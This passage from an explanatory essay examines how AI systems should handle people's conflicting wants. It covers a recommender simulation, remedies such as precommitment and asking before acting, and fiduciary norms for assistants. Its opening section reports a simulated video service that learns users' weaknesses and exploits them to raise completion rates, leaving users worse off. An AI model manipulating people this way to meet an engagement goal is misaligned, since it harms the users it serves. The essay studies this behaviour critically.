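where D measures how far the video is from her tastes and B how far its tricks are from the ones that work on her. Watching is worth 10 − 100D² to her, and doing something else is worth 0.

Suppose one video suits her tastes well but has few effective tricks (D² = 0.05, B² = 0.70). It is worth 5 to her, and she finishes it 47% of the time. A second video suits her tastes less well but has more effective tricks (D² = 0.12, B² = 0.13). It is worth −2 to her, but the service recommends it because she finishes it 78% of the time.

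In the simulation, users finished 77% of the videos chosen by a service with full information about their tastes and weaknesses, but the service left them worse off, with an value of −2.4 per video. When a service always picked the video closest to their tastes, users finished only 46%, but the videos were worth about +3 to them. Services that started with partial information, or none, moved towards the harmful result as they learned from what people watched.

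Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving a system information about people's biases is more dangerous than giving it information about their values, and that it should learn the values directly. Their simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because its services do harm only when they are designed to get people to finish videos. With that goal, even a service that starts with information only about people's tastes will eventually learn their weaknesses. Changing the goal would be safer than hiding the biases, but the designer would then have to specify which features people care about and which are tricks, a distinction Gorman and Armstrong settled by assumption.

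### What each remedy assumes

Designers have several ways to rely less on engagement, and each assumes something about which of a person's wants to trust.

| Remedy | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users what they want | People know what they want and say so | They misjudge what they will like later, or rarely answer |
| Let users commit in advance | The earlier plan deserves priority | They have changed their minds, or never foresaw the temptation |
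| Stay uncertain and ask before acting | The person's answer at that moment is a good guide | The moment of asking is the moment of craving |
| Follow norms for the assistant's role | People can agree on what a good assistant does | The norms conflict or leave the case open |

The simplest remedy is to ask users what they want, but Milli and colleagues note that users rarely answer surveys or click buttons such as "do not recommend". Even a few such responses could help a platform learn whether people watch for longer because the videos are better or because they are harder to stop watching.

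The phone experiment suggests a useful design for commitment. Suppose Bob tells his assistant not to buy cigarettes and to wait a day before acting on any change to that instruction. If he has really reconsidered, he loses only one day. If he has a craving, it will probably have passed by the time the change takes effect. The assistant doesn't have to distinguish a craving from a real change of mind. Most phones already have time limits, but users can override them immediately, which makes them much less useful against temptation. The 2026 paper by Allcott and colleagues discusses requiring apps to include time limits. A limit that people have to choose would still not help those who don't think they need one.

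Asking the user makes most sense when a mistake would be expensive. If an agent is 74% sure which flight a traveller wants and the wrong one would cost her $400, buying without asking loses her $104 on average, so a short question is well worth the interruption. For a $2 purchase, the expected loss is 52 cents, and the question may not be worth it. But if Bob gave instructions in the morning to restrain himself later, asking him at nine in the evening whether he wants cigarettes lets him override them.

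Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would include this kind of uncertainty among the norms for a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume that what someone wants in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would consider the values behind a request, sometimes giving them more weight than the request itself, and let those values change without manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate AI responses during training often already apply a standard for assistants, such as whether a reply is helpful or harmless, rather than reporting their own tastes.

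The law has long judged people who act on someone else's behalf by the standards of their role. A trustee who invests a client's money, for example, must follow accepted principles of prudent investment but needn't work out the client's every wish. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out how to design and audit AI systems for organisations that owe their clients duties of loyalty and care, as trustees, lawyers and doctors do. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which AI systems the law should hold to such duties, but they list duties that other researchers have suggested for AI assistants, including avoiding conflicts of interest, being open about what the system optimises and asking for the user's input when necessary. A 2022 European Union law already requires some companies that manage people's data to act in those people's best interests.

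Norms can also conflict within a single role or workplace. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) notes that nurses may emphasise care for the whole patient while physicians emphasise accurate diagnosis, so an AI system in a hospital needs more guidance than an instruction to behave professionally.

Some of these duties are easy to apply without knowing what the user wants. An assistant that earns its maker a commission on cigarettes has a conflict of interest whether or not Bob values smoking. Even without such a conflict, an assistant with a duty to act in Bob's best interests has to work out what those interests are before it can decide whether to place his order.
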